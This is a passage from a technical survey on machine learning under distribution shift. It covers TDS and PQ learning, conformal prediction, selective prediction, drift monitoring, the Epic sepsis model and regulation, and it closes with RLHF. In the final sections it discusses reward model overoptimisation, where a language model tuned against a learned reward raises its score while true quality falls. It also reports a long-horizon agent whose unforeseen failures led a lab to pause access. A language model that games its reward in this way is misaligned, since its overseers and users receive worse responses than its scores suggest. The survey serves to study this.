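A TDS learner only has to detect differences between P and Q that could affect the classifiers in H. Testing whether P and Q are the same would take far too much data. With 100 yes/no features, for example, there are about 10³⁰ possible inputs. Telling the uniform distribution from one that is uniform over a random half of them takes around 10¹⁵ samples, because the samples look alike until inputs begin to repeat.

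### Moment matching

Moment matching compares the averages of products of a few features, such as x₁x₂ or x₃²x₇:

1. Over the test inputs, compute the average of every product with up to k factors. Reject if any average differs noticeably from its value under P.
2. Otherwise, fit a polynomial of degree k to the training labels, accept, and classify each input by the polynomial's sign.

In 100 dimensions there are 5,151 products with up to two factors, counting the constant, about 4.6 million with up to four, and 1.7 billion with up to six.

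To see why matching averages can bound the error, let each of the 100 features be +1 or −1, with all combinations equally likely under P. Each classifier in H outputs 1 if two particular features are both +1, and 0 otherwise. Such a rule is a polynomial, for example

f = (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)/4

For two such rules f and h, the polynomial f + h − 2fh equals 1 where they disagree and 0 elsewhere, so its average over Q is the error of h on Q. Each term has at most four factors, and the absolute values of the coefficients add up to at most 4. So if every product's average under Q is within 0.01 of its average under P, the error of h is at most 4 percentage points higher on Q than on P. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1.5 million unlabelled test inputs are enough to check this for all the products at once, with 95% confidence.

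Most classifiers are not polynomials, so for them the proof needs two "sandwiching" polynomials, one never above f and one never below it, with a small average squared gap under P. The squared gap is itself a polynomial, so if the averages under P and Q match, the gap is small under Q too. A polynomial that is merely close to f on average under P would not be enough, because it could be far from f on inputs that are common under Q.

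The degree of the polynomials determines the running time. With Gaussian inputs, learning a linear classifier to within error ε requires a degree of about 1/ε², or about 100 for an error of 10%. Ignoring constants, the running time in 100 dimensions is 100¹⁰⁰ steps, which no computer could finish.

### The disagreement region

For linear classifiers, a learner that refuses only the test inputs on which plausible classifiers differ can refuse very few. Suppose the boundary is a line through the origin of a plane, and the training data determine its direction to within 0.01 radians either way. The plausible classifiers differ only in two thin wedges around the estimated line. Together the wedges span 0.04 radians out of 2π, so they contain 0.64% of Gaussian inputs.

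The learner counts how many test inputs fall in the wedges. If 70 of 10,000 do, its classifier is wrong on at most 0.7% of this test set, whatever Q is, because all plausible lines agree on the label of each input outside the wedges. If 3,000 do, the learner rejects the test set. In 100 dimensions, the same angular uncertainty would leave about 8% of Gaussian inputs undecided, so the learner would have to estimate the direction about 12 times as precisely to bring that share back to 0.64%.

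The method fails when the boundary can lie far from the origin. If the boundary is six standard deviations away, only one Gaussian input in a billion has label 1. A million training examples will then almost certainly all have label 0, which leaves the direction of the boundary unknown. Any input more than six standard deviations from the origin could lie beyond the boundary. In 100 dimensions a typical Gaussian input is about ten standard deviations from the origin, so nearly every input is undecided and the learner would reject the test set even without a shift.

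Moment matching works well in this case. If the averages of products of two features match those of the Gaussian, the squared distance from the origin along any direction averages 1. At most 1/36 of the inputs, or 2.8%, can then be at a distance of six or more along that direction. Matching products of up to four features lowers this bound to 3/6⁴, or 0.23%. The learner can therefore label everything 0 with a small error on any test set that passes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan combine the two methods, using the disagreement region when training examples with both labels are available and moment matching otherwise.

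### Running times and hard classes

The table gives their main results for d features and error ε. The exponents leave out constants and some logarithmic factors.

| Classifiers | Training inputs | Labels may be noisy | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, boundary through the origin | Log-concave, for example Gaussian | Yes | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Linear, any boundary | Gaussian | No | d^(log(1/ε)) |
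| Linear, any boundary | Gaussian, or uniform yes/no features | Yes | d^(1/ε²) |
| Intersections of k linear classifiers | Gaussian, or uniform yes/no features | Yes | d^(k⁶/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniform yes/no features | Yes | d^(log(s/ε)) |

With 100 features and an error of 10%, the second row gives about 40,000 steps if the hidden constants are 1, while the third gives 10²⁰⁰.

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gave the first efficient PQ learning algorithms for training distributions of this kind. These algorithms require sandwiching polynomials with a small average squared gap. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) requires only a small average gap, which often allows polynomials of much lower degree.

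Their algorithm looks for a polynomial whose average, counting only inputs that h labels 1, is much larger over the test inputs than over the training inputs. It refuses the inputs where the polynomial is large, does the same for inputs that h labels 0, and repeats. Each step removes a larger share of Q than of P. The algorithm only prevents the test averages from exceeding a fixed multiple of the training averages, because an exact match is not always possible. For example, if P is uniform between −1 and 1 and Q is uniform between 0 and 1, the system must answer on nearly all of Q, but no selection from Q has the same averages as P.

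For DNFs of size s, this lowers the running time from about d^√s to d^(log² s). When s is one million, the exponent falls from 1,000 to about 190, again ignoring constants. The improvement is large in theory, but neither algorithm could finish at that size.

Some classes are provably harder for TDS learning than for ordinary learning. Two examples are monotone functions, where switching a feature on never changes the label from 1 to 0, and convex sets under Gaussian inputs. For a fixed error, ordinary learning takes about 2^√d time for both, but Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that every TDS learner needs time exponential in d. With 100 features and constants of 1, ordinary learning takes about a thousand steps and TDS learning takes about 10³⁰.

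An example with 100 yes/no features, uniform under P, illustrates the difficulty. The label is 1 if more than 50 features are on and 0 if fewer are. Any labels for the inputs with exactly 50, about 8% of the total, keep the function monotone. Compare two worlds:

- Q is the same as P, and all these ties have label 0.
- Q is uniform over 10¹⁸ inputs chosen at random. The ties among them have label 1, and all other ties have label 0.

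With a million training examples and a million test inputs, the data almost certainly contain no repeated input and no training tie with label 1, so the learner cannot distinguish the two worlds. Completeness requires it to accept in the first world, so it usually accepts in the second too. Its errors on Q in the two worlds add up to at least about 8%, so one of them is at least about 4%. An ordinary learner does not have this problem, because ties with label 1 are too rare under P to matter.

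### Equivalence without assumptions on P

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that rejecting a whole test set (TDS learning) is as hard as choosing which inputs to refuse (PQ learning), up to polynomial factors, when P can be any distribution, although the first task seems much cruder. They convert any TDS learner that works for every P into a PQ learner.

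If the TDS learner accepts a test set, its classifier can answer every input in it. A rejection gives some information about individual inputs. For example, a learner might accept at least 99% of test sets drawn from P and at most 98% of those drawn from Q, with m inputs in each. If the inputs from P are replaced one at a time with inputs from Q, the acceptance rate falls by at least one percentage point over the m replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by at least 0.01/m. With the other inputs fixed at that step, the learner's decision is very weak evidence of whether the new input came from P or Q.

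The PQ learner combines many such weak tests to divide the inputs into regions:

- Where the TDS learner accepts within a region, the system uses the classifier it returns for that region.
- Where nearly all inputs come from Q, the system refuses.
- Where nearly all inputs come from P, the system gives any label, because inputs from Q rarely fall there.

The construction needs on the order of m² log(1/ε) successive tests. For m = 10,000 and ε = 5%, that is at least 300 million, so its value is theoretical rather than practical.

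Ordinary learning of linear classifiers is easy when one of them fits the data perfectly. With no assumption on P, TDS learning of linear classifiers is at least as hard as learning intersections of about 1/ε of them, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for intersections of even two. Requiring a margin between positive and negative examples does not help, because conjunctions of yes/no features have a margin and TDS learning of them is at least as hard as learning DNFs.

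The efficient algorithms in the table avoid this barrier by assuming a particular P. The equivalence does not apply to them because its construction runs the TDS learner on parts of P, and part of a Gaussian distribution is not Gaussian.

Label queries are another way round the barrier. Before it sees any test input, the learner may construct inputs of its own and ask for their labels. Klivans, Patel and colleagues give a polynomial-time PQ learner of this kind for linear classifiers and arbitrary P and Q. For a boundary through the origin, labels of ±1 and inputs scaled to length 1, it works as follows:

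1. Draw random Gaussian points and ask for their labels.
2. Multiply each point by its label and average the results. With suitable scaling, this average ŵ approaches the true weight vector w, which has length 1.
3. Once ŵ is within γ/3 of w, answer only if |ŵ·x| is at least 2γ/3.

For any input, ŵ·x and w·x differ by at most γ/3, so every answer is correct. The system also answers every input at least γ from the boundary. If too few training inputs are that far away, the learner first changes the coordinates to move some of them away from the boundary, then repeats the procedure on the inputs it still cannot answer.

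With 100 features, γ = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the paper's formula gives about 150 million queries for one round. The constants are surely larger than necessary, but even with fewer queries, a radiologist could not label a random combination of pixel values, because it doesn't look like a scan.

### Noisy labels and the joint error

Most of the guarantees so far assume that some rule in H is perfect on both P and Q. Without this assumption, the guarantees again include the joint error λ.

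Being allowed to refuse protects a TDS learner against unfamiliar inputs, but not against changes in the labels of familiar ones. In the earlier example, the correct threshold is 0.4 at the training hospital and 0.6 at the new one. Suppose the scores have the same uniform distribution at both. Completeness then requires a TDS learner to accept, because the input distribution has not changed. A classifier with a threshold of 0.4 has an error rate of 20% on Q, which equals λ in this example. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that no TDS learner can avoid an error of order λ.

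In PQ learning, noise also forces a choice between errors and refusals. Write λ = λ_P + λ_Q, where the two parts are the errors of the best joint classifier on P and on Q, and let opt be the lowest error on P in H. If the system may refuse a share η of inputs from P, Chandrasekaran and colleagues guarantee an error on Q, not counting refusals, of at most

λ_Q + (λ_P + opt)/η + ε

The factor 1/η comes from the density ratio. Inputs more than 1/η times as common under Q as under P make up less than η of P, so an algorithm that refused them all would stay within the limit. On the remaining inputs, a shift can multiply the errors by at most 1/η. If λ_P, λ_Q and opt are each 1%, the bound is 21% + ε with η = 10%, and about 15% + ε with η = 14%. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that in some simple cases, either the error or the refusal rate must be of order √λ_P, which is 10% in this example.

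### Shift multiaccuracy

The classical bound adds the classifier's error on P to λ and a divergence, which makes it loose when labels are noisy. The usual definition of TDS learning with noisy labels has the same flaw, because it allows an error of λ + opt + ε. If P and Q are identical, λ is twice opt, so a classifier with three times the optimal error still satisfies the definition.

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the extra term by changing what the learner minimises. The shift multiaccuracy error of h is

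SMA(h) = the maximum over c in H of [ Q(h ≠ c) − err_P(c) ]

If it is zero, h disagrees with each classifier in H on Q no more often than that classifier errs on P. With h* again the classifier that achieves λ, the first step of the classical proof and the definition of SMA give

err_Q(h) ≤ err_Q(h*) + Q(h ≠ h*) ≤ err_Q(h*) + err_P(h*) + SMA(h) = λ + SMA(h)

SMA(h) doesn't use deployment labels, so a learner can estimate it. Stavropoulos also shows that SMA(h) is at most a divergence between the input distributions of P and Q, plus the same quantity as SMA(h) computed on P instead of Q. An existing algorithm can bring the quantity on P close to zero by repeatedly calling an ordinary noise-tolerant learner. The resulting bound is λ plus the divergence and doesn't include the classifier's error on P. In the earlier case of 10% label noise and no shift, the bound falls from 30% to 20%.

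This guarantee can reduce accuracy. Suppose 10% of the training labels are wrong at random, the inputs do not shift, and H contains both the correct rule and its reverse. The correct rule disagrees with the reverse on every input, but the reverse errs on only 90% of P, so the correct rule has a shift multiaccuracy error of 10%. A classifier that follows the correct rule but flips one answer in ten at random has a shift multiaccuracy error of zero. If every label at the deployment site is the reverse of the correct one, λ is 90%, the correct rule errs on 100% of inputs and the randomised classifier errs on 90%. If nothing changes, the correct rule errs on 10% of the noisy labels and the randomised classifier errs on 18%.

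When P and Q are identical, the classifier that the new definition accepts may still have nearly twice the optimal error. Another efficient procedure can turn such learners into one with an error close to opt. The new definition therefore includes ordinary learning with noisy labels as a special case and inherits its known lower bounds. For linear classifiers and Gaussian inputs, methods based on estimated averages, such as gradient descent and moment matching, need time of at least about d^(1/ε), where d is the number of features and ε is the error allowed above λ. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is 10²⁰ steps if the hidden constant is 1.

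From labelled training scans and its own unlabelled ones, a hospital can estimate everything in Stavropoulos's bound except λ.

### From linear classifiers to neural networks

The efficient algorithms need training inputs with a known, regular distribution, but the pixel values of scans are neither Gaussian nor independent yes/no features. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan note that a learner can also test this assumption on the training inputs. However, real scans would almost certainly fail the test, and the learner would then never accept a test set.

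*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends TDS learning to neural networks and regression. For bounded training distributions, its running times match the best known for ordinary learning with guarantees. But practical training methods, such as gradient descent on a large network, lack such guarantees even when the distribution doesn't change.

Rejectron has a different problem with large networks. A network flexible enough to fit any labels can agree with h on every training scan and disagree with it on every new one. The search in step 2 would therefore succeed immediately, and the system would refuse nearly everything, including new scans from P. The formula for the refusal rate would also give a high value, since d would be in the millions.

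Practical versions have to restrict the search, for example by limiting how the second network is trained. The restricted search may exclude the true rule, so the proof fails. The critic that Rosenfeld and Garg train to disagree with a model has the same limitation, so their bound needs an assumption about the critic. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) is motivated mainly by Rejectron but presents a statistical test for harmful shifts. Such a test can warn a hospital about a set of scans, but it does not bound the model's error.

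Slice-and-Dice is easier to approximate. Kalai and Kanade suggest building it from standard classifiers, for instance by weighting false alarms heavily in training. A hospital could take the scans that its model labels "cancer", train a second network to recognise those from the new site, and refuse the scans that this second network flags with high confidence. It would do the same for scans labelled "no cancer". Held-out training scans give a valid bound on the refusal rate under P, however the second network was trained. The bound on errors under Q no longer holds if that network misses unfamiliar scans that a better one would have flagged.

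These methods also rely on a clean training set. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) studies a learner that instead receives a single stream of inputs, some inserted by an attacker, and learns the correct label after each decision. Its error is the number of wrong answers plus the number of refusals of ordinary inputs. If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, then over T inputs this total grows only like log T for a fixed VC dimension. Otherwise, even some classes of VC dimension 1 force a total of order √T. For a million inputs, √T is 1,000 and ln T is about 14.

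*Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends PQ learning to imitation learning, where a system copies an expert's sequence of actions in an environment that may respond differently from before. Its algorithm, SeqRejectron, generalises Rejectron from single inputs to whole sequences, so the system can stop partway through a task when it reaches a situation that the expert's examples do not cover.

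## Keeping error rates under control after deployment

A system can give one answer, refuse to answer, or return a set of answers large enough to contain the correct one with a stated probability. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, builds such sets for any trained model.

Suppose a model predicts a tumour's diameter, and a hospital wants intervals that contain the true diameter 90% of the time. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

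1. Take 99 labelled scans that played no part in training, and record the model's absolute error on each. These are the calibration scans.
2. Find the 90th smallest error, say 0.8 cm.
3. For each new scan, report the model's prediction plus or minus 0.8 cm.

If the new scan comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains the true diameter. With n calibration examples and a permitted miss rate of α, the rule uses the error ranked (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. The probability that the set contains the truth, called the coverage, is then at least 1 − α.

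The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the joint distribution of the 100 examples does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The argument holds however bad the model is, although a bad model produces wide intervals.

The 90% coverage is an average over both calibration sets and patients. With 99 scans in each calibration set, coverage varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. If 10% of patients have an implant that confuses the model, coverage could be zero for them and 100% for everyone else.

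### Weighting the calibration examples

Suppose 20% of scans are blurred under the training distribution P and 60% under the deployment distribution Q. The model's error is at most 0.8 cm on 95% of sharp scans and 70% of blurred ones. Intervals of ±0.8 cm then have 90% coverage under P but only 80% under Q.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) corrects this by weighting each calibration error by the density ratio used in importance weighting. Here the ratio is 0.5 for a sharp scan and 3 for a blurred one. The new scan's error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite and weights it by the new scan's ratio. The interval's half-width is the smallest value such that errors up to that size carry at least 90% of the total weight. Coverage under Q is again at least 90% if the shift is a covariate shift and the ratios are correct.

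If the calibration set has 79 sharp scans and 20 blurred ones, their weights add up to 99.5. A new scan with a ratio of 12 would have 12/111.5, or 10.8%, of the total weight. This exceeds the permitted 10%, so its interval would be infinite. In effect, the method gives no useful answer when an input is too rare under P. As before, the guarantee does not cover inputs that never occur under P.

Weighting again reduces precision. A common formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives about 50 for these 99 scans. Bounds based only on the largest ratio can be far more pessimistic. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), the ratio is about 21 in one region and 0.99 elsewhere. Scaling a bound by the maximum divides the effective size of the calibration set by 21, while the formula leaves more than three quarters of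 it. The paper also shows that running the weighted method at a stricter level gives a guarantee that holds with high probability for the particular calibration set drawn, instead of on average over all such sets.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested their method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They created a covariate shift by resampling the test data and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction had 90.2% coverage without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting by the true ratios raised coverage to 90.8%.

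In practice, researchers have to estimate the ratios, for instance by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs. If the classifier assigns probability p to an input being from deployment, that input's weight is p/(1 − p). Two such classifiers both led to 91.0% coverage. But these data have only five input variables, and one of the classifiers had exactly the right form for the shift. The other sometimes gave a probability of 1, which makes the weight infinite, so the team capped its probabilities at 0.99. Estimating ratios for whole scans is much harder, and if the ratios are wrong, the guarantee no longer holds, even when no shift has occurred.

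### Paying for distance from exchangeability

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, need neither covariate shift nor density ratios. The user fixes a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration example in advance, usually giving more weight to recent ones, and the new example has weight 1. Then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the list of the model's errors and the distribution of the same list after the new example and example i swap places. Under exchangeability, a swap does not change the distribution, so every dᵢ is zero and the weights do not reduce coverage. If the examples are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of example i and the new example.

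Suppose a hospital has labelled one scan a day for 999 days, and the distribution drifts by at most 0.0001 a day in total variation. With equal weights, the bound allows coverage to fall by up to 10 percentage points. Weighting each scan by 0.99 to the power of its age in days reduces this to 2 points, but it also reduces the effective sample size from 999 to about 200. Setting every weight to zero would remove the loss but make every interval infinite.

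On records of Australian electricity use, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a substantial period, while coverage for the weighted version stayed close to the target.

The inequality holds for any kind of shift, including concept shift, but the hospital cannot compute the right-hand side without knowing how fast the distribution drifts. It also gives no useful guarantee after a large jump. For a single jump from P to Q, coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between them, so a 20-point change in class frequencies, like the one between Duke and Emory, could lower coverage from 90% to 70%.

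### Adjusting after each outcome

If the true outcomes become known soon after each prediction, the system can correct itself without any model of the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miss rate α with a working level αₜ and update it after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the interval at step t missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target of 0.1 and γ = 0.01, every miss lowers the working level by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and every hit raises it by 0.001.

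The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. If αₜ falls below 0, the interval becomes infinite and cannot miss, so the level rises again. If αₜ exceeds 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so the level falls. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. After T steps it equals its starting value α₁ plus γ times the sum of all the differences α − errₜ. Since that total change is limited, so is the sum:

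| average of errₜ − α | ≤ ( max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ ) / (Tγ)

With γ = 0.01, α₁ = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the right-hand side is 0.91/100, or 0.91 percentage points. Between 909 and 1,091 of the 10,000 intervals will miss, even if an adversary picks the data. The limit is 9.1 points after 1,000 outcomes and 91 points after 100, which allows any miss rate.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a weaker guarantee than the usual one, because it holds only on average over the stream. In an extreme case, every finite interval from a fixed calibration set is wrong after some date. Starting from a level of 0.1, the system misses 12 times in a row before its level drops below zero. It then gives about nine infinite intervals for each finite one, so the miss rate is on target even though every finite interval is wrong. The misses may also all fall on the same type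 of patient.

Real data can be much easier to handle. Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks, aiming for 90% coverage and using γ = 0.005. They show four stocks for which the fixed method clearly failed. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, for example, it did not cover the volatility of the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's average coverage over periods of about two trading years varied no more than it would if each day independently had a 90% chance of being covered. The adaptive method also performed well on the other eight stocks.

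The method is much better suited to predicting a stock's volatility, which is known at the end of the day, than to mammography, where outcomes can take years to arrive.

### Answering only when confident

A selective predictor gives a single answer when a confidence score exceeds a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person. Unlike a PQ learner, it usually relies on signals from the model itself, such as the probability the model assigns to its predicted class.

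To certify a threshold fixed in advance, developers test it on fresh labelled examples and apply the exact binomial calculation to those the system answers. If the system answers 29 examples without a mistake, its error rate on answered inputs is at most 10%, with 95% confidence. A system that makes mistakes needs more examples. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate that a system with a true error rate of 5% needs 179 answered examples for an 80% chance of certifying the 10% limit. Certifying 50 patient groups at once takes 450 examples per group, or 13,407 if the true error rate is 9%.

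Such certificates can be practical when the input distribution does not change. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) used 1,000 images to calibrate a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92.9% accuracy, setting a 5% limit on the error rate. With the best rule for deciding when to answer, the classifier answered 84.8% of test images and got 2.05% of those wrong. A score based on how far an image's features lie from those of familiar examples did worse, and with 250 calibration images it yielded no threshold that could be certified at the 5% limit. Gogulapati does not extend the guarantee to shifted data.

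Priye and colleagues tested what happens to certificates under two kinds of shift. Their models sort users' requests by intent, and some requests are out of scope, meaning that they fit none of the known intents. In one set of experiments the share of out-of-scope requests rose, which is a label shift. In the other, the team turned some of the confident correct answers into errors and left the inputs unchanged, which is a concept shift. They ran 30 repetitions for each of five models, with these average results:

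| Change after certification | Response | Correct among answered | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | None | 75.3% | Not given |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting, class ratios known | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting, ratios estimated | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Concept shift of 5% | Recalibration on new labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Concept shift of 10% | Recalibration on new labels | None answered | 0% |

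Reweighting corrected for the label shift, but the system then answered fewer than half the requests. With estimated density ratios, it answered more requests but was right less often. Density ratios cannot help with the concept shift, because the input distribution has not changed and every ratio is 1. New labels can help if some group of confident answers is still reliable enough. If a tenth of even the most confident answers are wrong, no threshold can bring the error rate below a 10% limit, and the only safe policy is to answer nothing.

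### Drift alarms and their delay

A hospital that can't label every case can still monitor the model's inputs and outputs for changes. An alarm on the inputs compares recent scans with the training scans. An alarm on the outputs tracks, for example, how often the model recommends a recall. Neither needs labels, so both can react quickly. An output alarm could have caught the excessive recall rates in the London mammography study. But these alarms also go off for harmless changes, and they miss a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

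An alarm that monitors a model's errors can detect any shift that increases them, once it has enough labels. One way to build it is with conformal prediction. If the data are exchangeable, each new error is equally likely to have any rank among the earlier ones, so a run of high ranks is evidence of a change.

The delay can be long. Suppose a system handles 400 cases a day, and doctors check a random 5% of them, or 20 a day, with results after two weeks. The error rate suddenly rises from 5% to 8%. Because the hospital tests for a change repeatedly, it limits the chance of a false alarm to about one in a thousand per test. By the normal approximation, it needs about 900 labelled cases for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Collecting them takes 45 days, and the last results arrive two weeks later. By then the system has handled about 23,600 cases and made some 700 more errors than it would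 have at the old rate. If the error rate had risen only to 6%, the hospital would need about 7,600 labelled cases, which would take more than a year to collect.

Priye and colleagues found similar delays when they simulated a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic. It detected a concept shift of 2.5% within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. They conclude that monitoring reacts too slowly to protect the cases a system has already answered. Unlike a certificate, which is supposed to prevent a failure, an alarm limits how long the failure lasts.

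### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that predicts sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the first version, a logistic regression trained with a regularisation penalty.

Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, based on studies at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three later studies by outside researchers, with 922,754 cases, and found an AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external values that ranged across hospitals from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. Distribution shift probably explains only part of these differences. The model used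 antibiotic orders as a predictor, although doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, and outside researchers defined sepsis differently from Epic.

In 2022, Epic released a second version, based on decision trees, that each hospital can fine-tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it at four US health systems from the day it went live. Their data cover 227,091 hospital visits between 2023 and 2025, 7,401 of them with sepsis. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently on the same patients. The team ignored scores produced after a patient met the criteria for sepsis.

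| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of version 2 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits that were sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new one did better at every site. But even after local fine-tuning, the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could miss many cases or get too many false alerts. At Michigan, about seven in eight flagged visits were false alarms. That share also depends on how common sepsis is. If sepsis had been as rare at Michigan as at MetroHealth, the same 60% sensitivity and 83% specificity would have meant that only 6% of flagged visits were sepsis.

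The 60% also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the system hides scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, and Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases the model caught there from 60% to 42%.

Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital validate the model on its own patients. As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, according to Epic, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

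### What regulators ask for

Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 15 requires such systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Their instructions must state their accuracy and how the provider measured it. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults and, where appropriate, protected against inputs designed to fool them. The article sets no maximum error rate and does not require providers to name the deployment distributions for which the stated accuracy holds.

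The European Union Aviation Safety Agency comes closer to asking for an ambiguity set. Its guidance on machine learning tells applicants to define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as altitude, weather and lighting. Applicants must show that their data represent this domain, and the system should monitor its inputs and alert users when it is operating outside the domain.

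## Applying these methods to language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it on a very large collection of text, then tune it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Users then send prompts unlike those used in the tuning, so the tuned behaviour has to persist under a distribution shift.

Researchers have not agreed on a distance for text that separates harmless changes from meaningful ones. A common choice is edit distance, which *AdaptDel* (2025) defines as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Deleting "no" from "the scan shows no tumour" reverses the meaning with a single edit, while translating the sentence into French changes almost every word but preserves the meaning.

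An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as running a program, and reads the results, so its actions change its later inputs. If each step has a 0.1% chance of leading to a situation unlike any in training, the chance of reaching such a situation within 1,000 steps is 63%. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff observed new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed, and the company paused access while it built new tests and safeguards.

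### The KL penalty as a limit on shift

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to tune a language model, creates its own distribution shift. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to score responses as those people would. They then tune the language model to raise the average score of its responses. The reward model has typically been trained on responses like those of the starting model π₀, but it is then used to score responses from the tuned model π.

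Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from π₀. In the form given by *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training should

maximise over π: E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, and β is the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the tuned model's responses, measured in nats.

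Pinsker's inequality turns this divergence into a guarantee. The total variation distance between two distributions is at most √(KL/2), so no event's probability can change by more than that. Let P consist of the training prompts with responses from π₀, and Q of the same prompts with responses from π. If the reward model's error is the share of responses it misjudges, then

err_Q ≤ err_P + √(KL/2)

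At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, the error rises by at most 10 percentage points. From 2 nats upwards, the limit is at least 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. A bound that is tighter for large divergences, √(1 − e^(−KL)), still allows a rise of 99.998 points at 10 nats.

In practice, values are often far above 0.02. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from π₀ and keeps the one with the highest score. Its divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Its maximum density ratio is n, because each response has only n chances to be drawn. The table compares the two resulting limits for a reward model with an optimistic 1% error on P.

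| Responses drawn | KL in nats | Limit on error from Pinsker | Limit from the density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 32% | 2% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 97% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | None | None |
| 60,000 | 10 | None | None |

Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning has no built-in cap on the density ratio, and Gao and colleagues found that it used far more KL divergence. The divergence also adds up over tokens, so an average of 0.02 nats per token comes to 10 nats over a 500-token response.

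### High scores without better responses

To find out what happens at these larger divergences, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts and optimised language models against those. The true score, given by the large model, first rose and then fell. For best-of-n it followed

true score = d(a − bd), where d = √KL

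The constants a and b depend on the reward model's size and training data. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that d, where the KL is four times as large. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The curve helps developers decide when to stop, but they need some true scores to fit it.

In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. It made the true score level off sooner, but didn't change the score at a given KL divergence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead states that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that their result may depend heavily on the training settings, so the two claims may describe different cases.

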